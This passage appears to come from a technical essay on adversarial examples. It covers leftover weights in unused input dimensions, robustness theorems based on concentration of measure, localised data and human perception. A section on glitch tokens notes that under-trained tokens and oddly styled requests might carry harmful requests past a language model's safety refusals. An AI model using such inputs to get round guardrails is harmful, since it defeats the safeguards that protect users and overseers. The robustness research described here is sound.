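An attacker can use them, though. Take a classifier with 3,072 inputs whose training data use only 20 dimensions. The calculation is simplest if these are 20 particular colour values, while the other 3,052 are mid-grey in every image and the program counts mid-grey as zero. A common choice is to draw the starting weights from a bell curve with standard deviation 1/√3072, or about 0.018. The average absolute size of such a weight is about 0.0144. Suppose the classifier gives some image a score of 1. The attacker changes each of the 3,052 unused values by ε, in the direction that lowers the score, and the score falls by

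$$3052 \times 0.0144 \times \varepsilon \approx 44\,\varepsilon$$

The score reaches zero when ε is about 0.0228, or 5.8/255, which is within the standard budget of 8/255. At the full budget, it falls to about −0.4, even though the 20 values that carry all the information about the label haven't changed.

Random changes of the same size in the same places typically shift the score by only 0.02. The classifier therefore goes wrong at points where someone has made thousands of small effects add up, and "unconstrained" doesn't imply that it goes wrong at a typical point near the data.

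The danger also depends on the threat model and on how far training has gone. The smallest off-subspace change that brings the score to zero has a straight-line (ℓ2) length of about 1, twice the standard ℓ2 budget. If further training had raised the score to 2, even the ℓ∞ attack would need a change of 11.6/255 and would fail.

Leftover weights can't be the whole explanation of adversarial examples. If two copies of a classifier start training from different random weights, their leftover weights are unrelated, and a change that exploits one set acts like random noise on the other. But Goodfellow and colleagues found that the same adversarial example often fools several networks, so some of the weakness must come from what networks learn from the data.

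### Networks with more layers

*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) extended the argument to a network with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit is a ReLU with its own weighted sum of the inputs and is active when that sum is positive. The gradient for each unit's weights is again a combination of training examples, so the parts of the weights outside the subspace keep their starting values.

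Let d be the number of inputs, ℓ the number of unused dimensions, m the number of hidden units and k the number of units that are active on a given input. Melamed and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16), the gradient of the output in the unused directions has a length of at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}$$

With 3,072 inputs, 20 used dimensions and half the units active, this is about 0.5, compared with about 1 for the linear classifier. The bound grows as the data use fewer dimensions.

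A steep gradient doesn't guarantee an adversarial example, because the slope could flatten out nearby. Melamed and colleagues also proved that, under further conditions, moving an input off the subspace flips its predicted label. The same direction, or its opposite, works for every input in the subspace, and only the distance differs. As the number of dimensions grows, the required distance stays about the same for a given output, while the length of a typical input increases.

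The theorem doesn't give useful numbers for a realistic network. It requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1)·log(m²d), so for the 3,072-input example it covers networks with at most eight hidden units. Even then, if a quarter of the units are active and push towards the other label, the proof guarantees that a perturbation will flip an output of 1 only if its length is about 45. By comparison, an input whose values are all about 1 in size has a length of 55. The proofs also assume that training changes only the first layer, though Melamed and colleagues saw the same effect in small experiments that trained every layer.

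Deeper networks are harder to analyse after training, but theorists know a good deal about them before training. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) covers networks with random weights and a fixed number of layers. It proves that for any given input with d dimensions, with high probability, a change about 1/√d as long as the input flips the sign of the output. For 3,072 dimensions, 1/√d is 1.8%, but the theorem multiplies this by a constant that grows exponentially with the number of layers.

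The flip happens because the network is almost linear in a fairly large ball around the input. In high dimensions, the weights of a random linear function are nearly perpendicular to any given input. The function's score is therefore tiny compared with what its weights could produce, and a small step in the right direction can change its sign. Earlier proofs covered only two-layer networks, or networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) extends this work to convolutional networks, which researchers often use for images.

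A random network has learned nothing, so flipping its output isn't a meaningful mistake. But the result matters because it describes the function that training starts from, which may remain wherever training has no effect. However, Bartlett and colleagues also proved that if the number of layers grows fast enough with the number of inputs, a random network's output is nearly constant, so no small change flips it. They left open whether trained networks stay close enough to linear to have adversarial examples for the same reason.

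### Smaller starting weights and weight decay

If leftover weights cause the misbehavior, a developer can make them smaller. Melamed and colleagues showed that the off-subspace gradient shrinks in proportion to the starting weights. If the weights start with a standard deviation of 1/(d√2) instead of 1/√d, the gradient is at most 1/√d, and an attacker needs a change about as large as the input. For an input of 3,072 values, the starting weights would be about 78 times smaller. In the linear example, the attacker would then have to move each unused value by about 455/255, more than its whole range.

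*Weight decay* has the same effect more slowly. It shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step. Training on the examples restores the weights that affect their scores, but not the leftover ones. With a step size of 0.1 and a decay strength of 0.0005, shrinking the leftover weights 78-fold takes about 87,000 steps, or 220 passes through CIFAR-10 in batches of 128 images. A developer can also add random noise to the training images, so that training corrects the weights in the unused directions too.

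Melamed and colleagues trained a three-layer network from smaller starting weights on MNIST digits that they had reduced to their 32 strongest directions. Attackers then needed larger changes to fool the network, both when they had to stay outside the subspace formed by those directions and when they could change anything. Attacks inside the subspace worked about as well as they had with larger starting weights.

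This is a serious problem for the premise that nothing constrains a model away from its data. Ordinary design choices constrain it there without any extra examples. These choices don't necessarily make the model correct, but in the subspace case a model that ignores the unused directions is correct, because those directions carry no information about the label.

### Photographs do not lie in a flat subspace

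Real images fit the theory only roughly. In CIFAR-10, according to Melamed and colleagues, 98 directions account for 90% of the variation and 216 for 95%. Images still vary slightly in the remaining directions, so training does adjust the weights there. Prach and Lampert's experiments suggest that it adjusts them substantially, since an ordinary network could label most test images from low-variation directions alone. A network can therefore be fragile in a low-variation direction because of something it learned there.

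The data manifold is also curved, so a direction that points off it at one photograph may run along it at another. Training on one photograph can therefore change a weight that training on another would not, and the argument about leftover weights no longer applies. Melamed and colleagues list the curved case as an open problem.

A more abstract result does cover curved manifolds. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) describes a theorem that Anders and colleagues proved in 2020. For any smooth manifold with fewer dimensions than the space around it, one can construct a function that is zero everywhere on the manifold but has almost any chosen slope in the directions that leave it. Adding this function to a classifier's scores doesn't change them on natural inputs but can make the classifier arbitrarily fragile right next to those inputs, so perfect behaviour on the manifold doesn't guarantee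 good behaviour off it.

The same theorem also allows a defender to add a function that cancels a bad slope, so it shows only that classifiers with and without bad slopes exist. It does not determine which kind training produces. *How to track your tangent space* points out that a network's limited capacity, the training algorithm and any explicit penalties all restrict the off-manifold slopes of trained networks. In its experiments those slopes were highly informative, which they would not be if they were arbitrary.

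### Decision regions without a training example

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2022), in *On the Relationship Between Adversarial Robustness and Decision Region in Deep Neural Network*, recorded which units in the last layer before the output were positive for each input. All inputs with the same pattern form one decision region. A layer with D units has up to 2^D patterns, so when D is large, any dataset can reach only a small share of them. They call the regions that contain at least one training example the *populated region set*, and they divided the number of these regions by the number of training images.

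This ratio can differ widely between networks with similar test accuracy. For example, two CIFAR-10 networks with the same design, trained with different batch sizes, had ratios of 0.99 and 0.007. In the first, almost every training image had a region to itself. In the second, all 50,000 images shared about 350 regions, and that network kept more of its accuracy under every attack that Park and colleagues tried. Among 947 models trained on three datasets, those with lower ratios mostly had higher robust accuracy.

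They also compared 1,000 correctly classified test images in populated regions with 1,000 in empty ones. The images in empty regions were easier to attack. This is the study's most direct evidence that networks behave worse where they have no training examples. But the network still classified at least 1,000 images in empty regions correctly, which is evidence against the idea that a network is always wrong there.

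The robustness figures look too high. The ordinary networks in the study kept 33% to 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255, where a strong attack usually brings an ordinary network's accuracy close to zero. Park and colleagues found that some of their attacks failed because the gradient was exactly zero, which gave the attack no direction to follow. They also designed a penalty that pulls training images of the same class into one region, and reported 54.5% robust accuracy for one network, against 53.8% with adversarial training. It would be surprising if the penalty really matched adversarial training without using attacked images, and zero gradients could explain part of the score.

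The pattern may have another explanation. Networks were more confident about training images in the most crowded region of each class, and overturning a confident answer usually takes a larger change. An image in an empty region may be easy to attack because it is an unusual picture close to another class. The emptiness of its region may result from this rather than cause the weakness.

### Tokens that training missed

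In a language model, the leftover weights are easy to find. The model reads text as *tokens*, which are words, fragments of words or single bytes from a fixed vocabulary. For each token, it stores a list of numbers called an *embedding*. Developers usually build the vocabulary separately, often from a smaller collection of text, so some tokens hardly ever occur in the model's training text.

Each token corresponds to an input vector with a 1 in that token's position and 0s everywhere else. A token that never occurs in training is therefore an unused dimension, and the subspace argument applies exactly. If the model has separate input and output embeddings, the unseen token's input embedding stays at its initial value, or shrinks towards zero under weight decay.

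Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, used such traces to search for under-trained tokens in a wide range of models. They took the most suspicious 2% of each vocabulary, gave the model prompts in which each of these tokens was the obvious next token, and counted a token as confirmed under-trained if the model gave it a probability below 1%. They typically confirmed between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary. Many of the tokens in GPT-2 were pieces of usernames. People call under-trained tokens *glitch tokens* because the model may produce made-up or garbled text when one appears in a prompt.

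Two of the models, GPT-NeoX and OLMo, make a good natural experiment because they use essentially the same vocabulary. GPT-NeoX's developers built the vocabulary from the same data they used to train the model, and Land and Bartolo confirmed 10 under-trained tokens there. OLMo's developers reused the vocabulary but trained on different text, and their model had 178. Counts of training text are consistent with this result. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that many of the 141 glitch tokens Rumbelow and Watkins catalogued in 2023 never occur in a public corpus of 9 billion tokens.

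Current models also have such gaps. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) examined the tokens for single bytes in four open models. UTF-8, the standard way of storing text, never uses 13 of the 256 possible byte values. In all four models, the embeddings for those 13 values were near their starting length or had shrunk, while those for all the other bytes that encode non-English characters showed clear signs of training. In Qwen3.8-27B, the untrained embeddings had a length of about 0.23, compared with 0.93 for a typical token. A model's behaviour in an unexplored region matters only if an attacker can get there, and nobody can produce these 13 tokens by typing valid text, so they are harmless in practice.

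Training can also cover every token but miss some of the ways they combine. Qwen3.8's vocabulary hardly covers the Amharic script, so 45% of its tokens for Amharic text are byte tokens, which encode fragments of characters. Training adjusted these tokens often, but Zhang and colleagues note that this happened mostly on other scripts and on rare characters.

*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a looser test and found far more problem tokens. It asked models to repeat each token, spell it and count its characters, and Qwen3.8-27B failed at least one of these tasks on 11.86% of its vocabulary. Most of those tokens are probably not under-trained in Land and Bartolo's sense, since a model can use a word well without being able to count its letters. One model described a game about building forts when it read "fortawesome" as a single token, but correctly described a library of icons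 when the word had a space in the middle. *GlitchPatch* repaired 85% of the failing tokens, on average over ten models, by giving the model the same characters as a different sequence of tokens. In those cases the model could do the task and had failed because of the particular token used to represent the text.

### Unvisited inputs that models get right

A text can be split into tokens in many ways, and the number of ways grows exponentially with the text's length. A typical tokenizer always splits a given text the same way, so the other splits don't appear in the training data of a model that uses it. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three chat models on 20 benchmarks with the questions split at random. On average, Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its usual performance, Llama-3.1-8B 87.7% and OLMo-2-7B 73.1%. The models should have failed badly if unvisited inputs produced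 arbitrary behaviour. Models that did better on normally tokenized text also kept more of their performance.

Sometimes models did better with the unfamiliar tokenization. Llama's tokenizer cuts long numbers into groups of three digits from the left, which puts the breaks in the wrong places for arithmetic. When Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits from the right, as people do with commas, accuracy on ten-digit addition and subtraction rose from 36.5% to 70.2%.

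How well a model handles an input depends on more than which inputs it has seen. Models that had only been through *pretraining*, the long first stage on huge amounts of text, seemed to understand oddly split questions but answered in misspelled nonsense. Zheng and colleagues think these models treated the odd splits as spelling mistakes and imitated them. After a much smaller stage of training on instructions and answers, the models replied fluently to such questions, although this stage used only ordinary splits.

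This matters for safety training, which also covers far less text than pretraining. An under-trained token is rare throughout training, whereas pretraining may cover an unusual style of request well even if safety training doesn't. The model may then interpret a harmful request in that style correctly but not refuse it. Land and Bartolo warn that under-trained tokens might help people get around a model's guardrails by pushing it outside its training distribution. Zheng and colleagues' results suggest that what a model learns in a small later training stage can carry over to inputs that stage never included, but they measured this on random splits. In the linear example, a random change moved the score by 0.02, while a chosen change of the same size moved it by 1. Good average behaviour on inputs missing from training is therefore weak evidence about the worst input an attacker can find.

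## The argument that no classifier can be robust

The third premise of the argument for impossibility is that a model's bad inputs lie close enough to ordinary ones for an attacker to reach them. Salvatore and colleagues found evidence of this in a standard CIFAR-10 network, but a better network might not have the same fault. In 2018, several groups of theorists tried to prove the premise for every possible classifier. Their proofs rely on *concentration of measure*, the fact that in many high-dimensional spaces almost every point lies close to any set that is not very small.

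### Why almost every point is near the equator

A sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions consists of all lists of n numbers whose squares add up to 1. The average squared coordinate is therefore 1/n, and a typical coordinate has a size of about 1/√n, or 0.045 for n = 500. In high dimensions, the values of any one coordinate across the sphere closely follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1/√n.

Any direction can be called north, and a point's coordinate in that direction is then its height above the equator. In 500 dimensions, about 95% of the sphere lies less than 0.09 above or below the equator, whichever direction is called north.

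On a sphere of radius 1, the southern hemisphere and all points within a distance of 0.1 of it together cover 55% of the surface in three dimensions. In 500 dimensions, they cover almost 99%, because 0.1 is more than two standard deviations of a random point's height relative to the equator. Increasing the distance to 0.2 in 500 dimensions leaves only about four millionths of the sphere uncovered.

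The isoperimetric inequality for the sphere, which goes back to Paul Lévy, states that a hemisphere grows the least of all sets that cover half the sphere when each is expanded by the same distance. A set made of scattered pieces has a larger boundary, so it grows more. Smaller sets must be expanded somewhat further to cover almost the whole sphere. If a classifier's mistakes form such a set, nearly every input has a mistake close by.

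### Rare errors on a sphere

Gilmer and colleagues worked this out for a toy task. The inputs lie on two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere an input is on. A simple classifier that measures the distance from the centre and puts its cut-off at 1.15 is always right, and no change smaller than 0.15 fools it.

Suppose, though, that a classifier gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong. Gilmer and colleagues proved that the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about

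$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where Φ⁻¹(1−μ) is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which the top share μ of a bell curve begins. The errors are as far as possible from everything else when they form a single cap around a pole. A cap that covers 1% of the sphere begins 2.33 standard deviations above the equator, and almost every other point is near the equator.

In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% therefore allows an average distance to the nearest error of about 0.10. Cutting the error rate a hundredfold, to 0.01%, increases that distance by only 60%, to about 0.17. To reach 0.3, the gap between the two spheres, a classifier could make only about one error in 100 billion.

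Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points from these spheres, and it made no mistakes on 20 million random test points. An attack restricted to the inner sphere still found mistakes at an average distance of 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. This is consistent with the bound, under which an error rate of even one in 10 million would limit the average distance to about 0.23. The team also trained three different architectures on training sets of various sizes. Wherever they could measure an error rate, the average distance to a mistake was close to the maximum the bound allows for that rate.

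The bound doesn't apply to a classifier that makes no errors, and one of the paper's networks made none after training on 50 million examples. Its hidden units squared their inputs, which made its decision boundary an ellipsoid. The whole ellipsoid lay between the two spheres, so neither sphere contained adversarial examples. After training on only one million examples, the same kind of network made no mistakes on 20 million random test points, but its ellipsoid lay outside the gap between the spheres along most of its 500 axes.

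The bound also requires data spread evenly over a sphere. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody removed that restriction in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018). Their theorem, as Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues describe it in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, applies to any data distribution. For any classifier with error rate μ, the share of inputs open to attack is at least the smallest probability that a set of inputs with probability μ can have after being enlarged by ε. If the distribution has strong concentration of measure, that minimum is close to 1 even for small ε. The theorem still requires the classifier to make some errors.

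### Classifiers that make no errors

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, dropped that requirement. They put all the classes on one sphere and assumed three things about the class under attack and the classifier:

- The class has a bounded density. Nowhere is it more than V times as dense as it would be if it covered the whole sphere evenly.
- The classifier assigns the class at most half of the sphere.
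- The classifier gives every point a label, so it can't decline to answer.

Then a random member of the class is either misclassified or within ε of a point with another label, with probability at least

$$1 - V\sqrt{\pi/8}\;\, e^{-(n-1)\varepsilon^2/2}$$

The points with other labels cover at least half the sphere, so expanding that set by ε covers nearly all of it. Only points in the small remainder are safe from attack. The density of the class is at most V times the uniform density, so a point drawn from the class is safe with probability at most V times the remainder's share of the sphere's area.

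For example, suppose two classes each fill one hemisphere of a 500-dimensional sphere, so that V = 2. The theorem then guarantees adversarial examples for about 90% of inputs at ε = 0.1 and for more than 99.99% at ε = 0.2.

This holds even for a perfect classifier, because almost every input in the example is close to the equator, where the correct label changes. An attacker who pushes an input across the equator turns it into a real member of the other class, and the perfect classifier correctly changes its answer. Shafahi and colleagues count this as an adversarial example because the new label differs from the original one. The usual budgets for photographs should be too small to change an image's correct label. If they are, a classifier that labels every image correctly is robust, and the theorem's assumptions can't all be true of photographs.

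### From the sphere to images

The values in an image run from 0 to 1, so images fill a cube and not a sphere. Shafahi and colleagues proved a similar theorem for the cube. For ℓ2 changes of size ε, the probability is at least

$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

where U is the highest density of the class compared with an even spread over the cube. The number of dimensions does not appear, although the diagonal of the cube grows as √n and is about 55 for CIFAR-10 images. If two classes each fill half the cube evenly, then U = 2, and the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5 is enough to attack at least 71% of inputs. But if the class is seven times as dense as an even spread at even one point, the guarantee at that budget disappears.

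The cube theorem is much weaker for ℓ∞ changes. A classifier could label images only by whether the first colour value is above or below one half. If each class fills its half of the cube evenly, an attacker with the standard budget of 8/255 can flip the label only when that value is within 8/255 of one half, as it is for about 6% of inputs. A sharper version of the theorem also guarantees about 6%, and this example shows that no proof could guarantee more for two such classes. Concentration of measure therefore can't explain why ordinary networks fail on nearly every image at this budget, even if photographs were spread as evenly as random noise.

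*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes that a smooth generator turns random inputs from a bell curve into images. The random inputs show concentration of measure, so most of them are close to inputs that produce an image with a different label. Because the generator is smooth, the two images are also close. However, a continuous generator with such inputs can't produce two classes with an empty gap between them, because moving gradually from one input to another also moves gradually from one image to the other. The assumption therefore rules out data with such a gap, for which a robust classifier is easiest to find.

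Shafahi and colleagues also checked whether high dimension is itself the problem. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. Ordinary networks became easier to fool as the images grew, but Shafahi and colleagues proved that the best possible classifier does not. Doubling the width of the images doubles both their ℓ2 length and the change needed to fool every classifier. Adversarially trained networks followed this rule closely, so the extra weakness of the ordinary networks came from their training.

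CIFAR-10 images and digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels have almost the same number of dimensions (3,072 and 3,136), yet networks trained on CIFAR-10 were far easier to fool. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of the photographs, which lowers their density. They call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed", since the limit on robustness depends on the data, the attacker's strength and how changes are measured.

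### Robust classifiers need localised data

The bounded-density assumption fails if nearly all of a class's probability lies in a tiny part of the input space. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) bases its reply mainly on this case. It calls such data "concentrated", a term easily confused with concentration of measure. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (Pal, Vidal and Sulam, 2024) changes the term to "localized".

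Localisation depends on how much of the input space the data occupy, whereas concentration of measure depends on how close most of the data lie to any sizeable subset of them. For example, in 3,072 dimensions, a cube with sides half as long as those of the full cube has about 10^−925 of its volume, so data spread evenly over the small cube are extremely localised. But if distance is the number of values an attacker changes, these data show exactly as much concentration of measure as data spread evenly over the full cube.

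Pal and colleagues proved two theorems. In the first, the data lie in a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions, and some classifier has an error rate of at most δ against ℓ2 changes of size ε. Then at least one class has a share 1 − δ or more of its probability in a set S with

$$\mathrm{Vol}(S) \le C\,e^{-n\varepsilon}$$

where C is the volume of the region that the classifier assigns to that class. To prove it, shrink that region by removing everything within ε of its edge. Any input the classifier gets right under every allowed change must be in what remains. In high dimensions, shrinking a region slightly removes almost all of its volume. A ball of radius 1 that loses a layer 0.1 thick keeps 73% of its volume in three dimensions, but only about 10^−23 in 500. A result called the Brunn–Minkowski inequality extends this to regions of any shape.

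The condition is less demanding than it looks, because Pal and colleagues also assume that all the data lie at least ε from the edge of the ball. A ball with a radius smaller by ε already has at most a share e^(−nε) of the full volume, so the theorem adds only the smaller constant C. Pal and colleagues later proved a version without that assumption, for attackers who can change a few values by any amount. For inputs with 3,072 values, this version limits a class to roughly a third of the cube only if the classifier can withstand changes to about 55 of them. A robust classifier therefore requires localised data, but not very much localisation when the attacker's budget is small.

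The second theorem of Pal and colleagues gives conditions under which a robust classifier must exist. Each class k needs a set S_k that holds at least 1 − δ of its probability, and at most a share γ of each class's probability may lie within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Under these conditions, some classifier has an error rate of at most δ + γ against changes of size ε. It labels everything within ε of S_k as class k, after removing any overlaps between classes. The distance has to be 2ε because if two inputs from different classes were closer than that, the point halfway between them would be within ε of both but could have only one label.

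The proof relies only on the gap between classes, not on the volume of the sets. For example, the two toy spheres of Gilmer and colleagues have no volume in the space around them, but a gap of 0.3 separates them, so a robust classifier exists. A classifier that makes a few errors on the inner sphere is still vulnerable, because the points of that sphere lie close to any sizeable part of it. Localisation therefore avoids the limits set by the theorems of Shafahi and colleagues, but not the earlier bound on classifiers that make errors.

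### An example that empties the bound

Pal and colleagues construct a case on the sphere used by Shafahi and colleagues. They pick a pole P and put class 1 within 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) of it, with every angle between 0 and 0.1 equally likely. Class 2 covers the rest of the sphere evenly. In high dimensions, nearly all the area of such a cap is near its rim, so spreading class 1 evenly over the angles makes its density enormous closer to P and infinite at P. V is then infinite, which makes the guarantee vacuous.

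Their classifier puts its boundary at the edge of class 1, so an attacker with ε = 0.01 can fool it on a tenth of class 1 and almost none of class 2. A boundary further out does much better. In 500 dimensions, with the boundary at an angle of 0.8 from the pole, an attacker with ε = 0.6 can't move any member of class 1 across it. The same attacker succeeds on fewer than one in 10,000 members of class 2, since nearly all of them are close to the equator, at an angle of about 1.57. Concentration of measure protects this classifier because it keeps class 2 far from the pole.

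Shafahi and colleagues had anticipated data with infinite density and suggested adding a little random noise to every image, which gives a thin data manifold some volume and makes the density finite. The density would still be enormous, because noise of up to 8 steps out of 255 in either direction spreads a CIFAR-10 image over a cube with only about 10^−3,694 of the volume of the full image space. Unless the class contains an astronomical number of very different images, the bound remains vacuous.

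### How localised photographs are

In June 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, calculated the volume of a box fitted around the images of each class and lined up with the directions in which those images vary. They used pictures of vegetable seeds, pictures of food, and AI-generated images sorted by the program that made them. For seed pictures of 32 × 32 pixels, the average box had a volume of about e^(−0.80n), where n = 3,072, or about 10^−1,067 of the full cube. The rate in the exponent rose from 0.80 to 2.91 for pictures of 96 × 96 pixels.

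With a volume that small, the cube theorem guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 28. Every possible image of this size is within 27.7 of a blank mid-grey square, so an attacker allowed a change that large can already replace any picture with that square.

The volume estimates are probably too low. The seed collection has only 300 original pictures per class, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues made at least 30,000 out of them by flipping, rotating, cropping and otherwise altering them. New photographs would vary more than these altered copies. But the theorem would matter at the standard ℓ2 budget only if the estimates were wrong by more than a thousand orders of magnitude.

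### Measuring concentration on image benchmarks

Since localisation doesn't determine how close photographs lie to a classifier's errors, Mahloujifar and colleagues tried to measure that distance. They looked for the set of errors that would leave a classifier as robust as possible. They grouped the images in the densest parts of the dataset, covered each group with a box, and treated everything outside the boxes as the error region. They then enlarged that region by ε and counted the test images inside it.

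On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the best region found held 14.2% of test images before the enlargement and 29.2% after it. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues had a similar ordinary error rate, 12.7%, but got 53.0% of images wrong under attack. Concentration of measure could therefore explain little more than half of its failures. The gap was much smaller on MNIST at ε = 0.3, where the best region held 8.3% of images after the enlargement and the adversarially trained network got 10.7% wrong under attack.

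The search covers only certain shapes of region, so better regions may exist. Later progress supports this. The most robust CIFAR-10 model on the RobustBench leaderboard misclassifies 24.7% of images under attack, which is less than 29.2%. This is consistent with the measurement, because 29.2% was never a proven minimum. A region that held 5.9% of test images at the start held only 18.1% after enlargement.

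Results are similar for ℓ2 changes. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set containing 1% of MNIST images whose average distance from a digit was 6.59. The errors of an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate were only 1.3 away on average. On CIFAR-10, Mahloujifar and colleagues found a region that contained 5.14% of test images and grew to only 5.83% when expanded by ε = 0.49, which is close to the standard perturbation budget.

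These results are strong evidence against the idea that the geometry of photographs forces networks to be as fragile as they are. They show that a suitable set of errors exists, but not that anyone can learn a classifier that makes exactly those errors.

### Why larger images are easier to attack

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also ran attacks, and their results seem more favourable to the pessimist's argument. They shrank each picture to four sizes, from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels, and trained 192 networks with various designs and defences. For each network, they found the mean squared change per colour value at which an attack succeeded on 90% of the images the network had classified correctly. As the pictures grew, this change for the most robust network at each size fell by a factor of about 6 for food images and more than 20 for AI-generated images.

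Part of the fall comes from measuring the change as a mean square. The larger pictures have 39 times as many values, so the same total change gives a mean squared change 39 times smaller. The ℓ2 size of the change rose in all three collections, from about 2.0 to 5.2 for the food pictures. Attacks on larger pictures needed more change in total but less per pixel.

A simple comparison suggests that this is a weakness of the networks and not a limit on all classifiers. One could shrink a 256 × 256 food picture by averaging each block of 4 × 4 pixels, then give the result to the network for 64 × 64 pictures. Averaging can't increase the mean squared change, so an attacker would need at least as large a mean squared change as on the small pictures. An attacker needed 0.000316 to fool the best network for small pictures, but only 0.0000865 to fool the best network trained directly on the larger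 ones. Shrinking the picture first might reduce ordinary accuracy, but it would make the larger pictures about as hard to attack as the small ones.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the effect comes from geometry, from the data or from the design of neural networks. Their localisation results rule out only the standard theorems as an explanation. They did not measure the gaps between classes, and they consider such measurement generally intractable for real images.

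### People as robust classifiers

Pal and colleagues, like Goodfellow, point to human vision. Small changes to a photograph of a dog hardly ever make people see a cat, which suggests that the gaps between classes are large enough. By the first theorem, this robustness also means that photographs must be localised. An advantage of this argument over the measurements is that it doesn't require estimating a volume in thousands of dimensions.

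The existence argument is somewhat circular, because researchers usually define the correct label of a photograph as the one people give it, so people can hardly do badly when tested against those labels. But the argument needs only the empirical fact that people's answers stay the same under small changes to the photograph.

The bigger difficulty is that nobody has attacked people as thoroughly as researchers attack networks. No one can calculate a gradient through a brain, so researchers have to find changes that fool a network and then show the results to people. A 2023 paper in *Nature Communications* reported that such changes bias people's choices in the same direction as the network's.

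Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo found a much larger effect in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023). They attacked adversarially trained networks by changing 224 × 224 pixel images by an ℓ2 distance of up to 30, then showed people the altered images for up to 0.8 seconds. People often reported the category the attack had targeted. Random changes of the same size had no effect. Two typical photographs from the collection are about 130 apart, so even the largest changes were less than a quarter of that distance.

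These changes are much larger than the usual budgets. An ℓ2 change of 30 moves the colour values of such an image by about 20 steps out of 255 (root mean square), while the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5 moves them by little more than 2. People also had less than a second to look. The experiments are good evidence that human vision has adversarial examples at larger budgets, and that an attacker can find some of them without access to a brain. They don't undermine the claim that people are robust at the budgets at which networks fail. But that claim rests on indirect attacks, and any measured robustness is only an upper bound on the true robustness.

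### Categories without a clean gap

Human vision is evidence that robust classifiers can exist for the things people recognise at a glance. Other categories may have no gap between them. Whether a business plan will make money has a correct answer, but a small change to the plan, such as opening a month later, could change that answer from yes to no. Under Pal and colleagues' definition, a robust classifier has to give the same answer for both versions, so it must be wrong about one of them.

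Even a simple mathematical rule can create such categories. Newton's method solves an equation by repeatedly improving a first guess. The equation z³ = 1 has three solutions among the complex numbers, and the first guess determines which one the method reaches. Colouring every possible first guess by the solution it leads to produces a fractal, in which every point on the boundary of one colour is also on the boundary of the other two. No finite set of examples shows exactly where this boundary runs.

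One reply is that a model can learn a boundary that isn't smooth. Every business plan still has a correct label, and if an attacker's change makes a plan unprofitable, the model is right to change its answer, so such cases are false alarms. But a model that has learned an intricate boundary only roughly will still make real errors all along it, and an attacker can search for them there.

The damage depends on how many inputs lie close to the boundary. With a smooth boundary and evenly spread data, halving ε roughly halves the share of inputs within ε of the boundary. The learning algorithm of Lange and colleagues needs a condition of this kind. With a fractal boundary, the share falls by less than half. For cats and trucks at ε = 8/255, the share is probably close to zero, since perturbations of that size hardly ever change people's answers. For business plans, it may become negligible only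 when ε is too small to matter to an attacker.

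## Whether adversarial examples lie where training data are sparse

The theorems don't settle the third premise, so it has to be tested by experiment. A trained network's bad inputs may lie close to ordinary ones even if geometry doesn't require it. The argument for impossibility also assumes that this happens because training supplied few or no examples at those inputs. It is easier to establish where the bad inputs lie than why the network gets them wrong.

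### The inputs a network is sure about

Salvatore and colleagues define a network's *perceptual manifold* for a class as the set of all inputs for which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9. For "cat", this set contains ordinary photographs of cats and any other inputs that meet the threshold.

One way to sample images that a classifier labels "cat" with probability above 0.9 is to start from random noise and repeatedly change it in the direction that raises that probability, keeping every colour value between 0 and 1. This is an adversarial attack that starts from noise and has no limit on the size of the change.

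They then measure how widely the samples spread. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the samples along perpendicular directions (the principal components), the *participation ratio* is

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

Samples that vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others have a ratio of k. A second method compares each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the second neighbour is typically 2^(1/d) times as far away as the first, which is 1.41 times in two dimensions and 1.035 times in 20.

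For a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% ordinary accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, the participation ratio gave the roughly 3,060 dimensions mentioned earlier, and the neighbour method gave at least 500. The same two methods gave about 10 and 20 for natural images. The gap was similar for ImageNet and for CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. CLIP's perceptual manifold for a string of random letters was as large as its manifold for "a photo of a bedroom".

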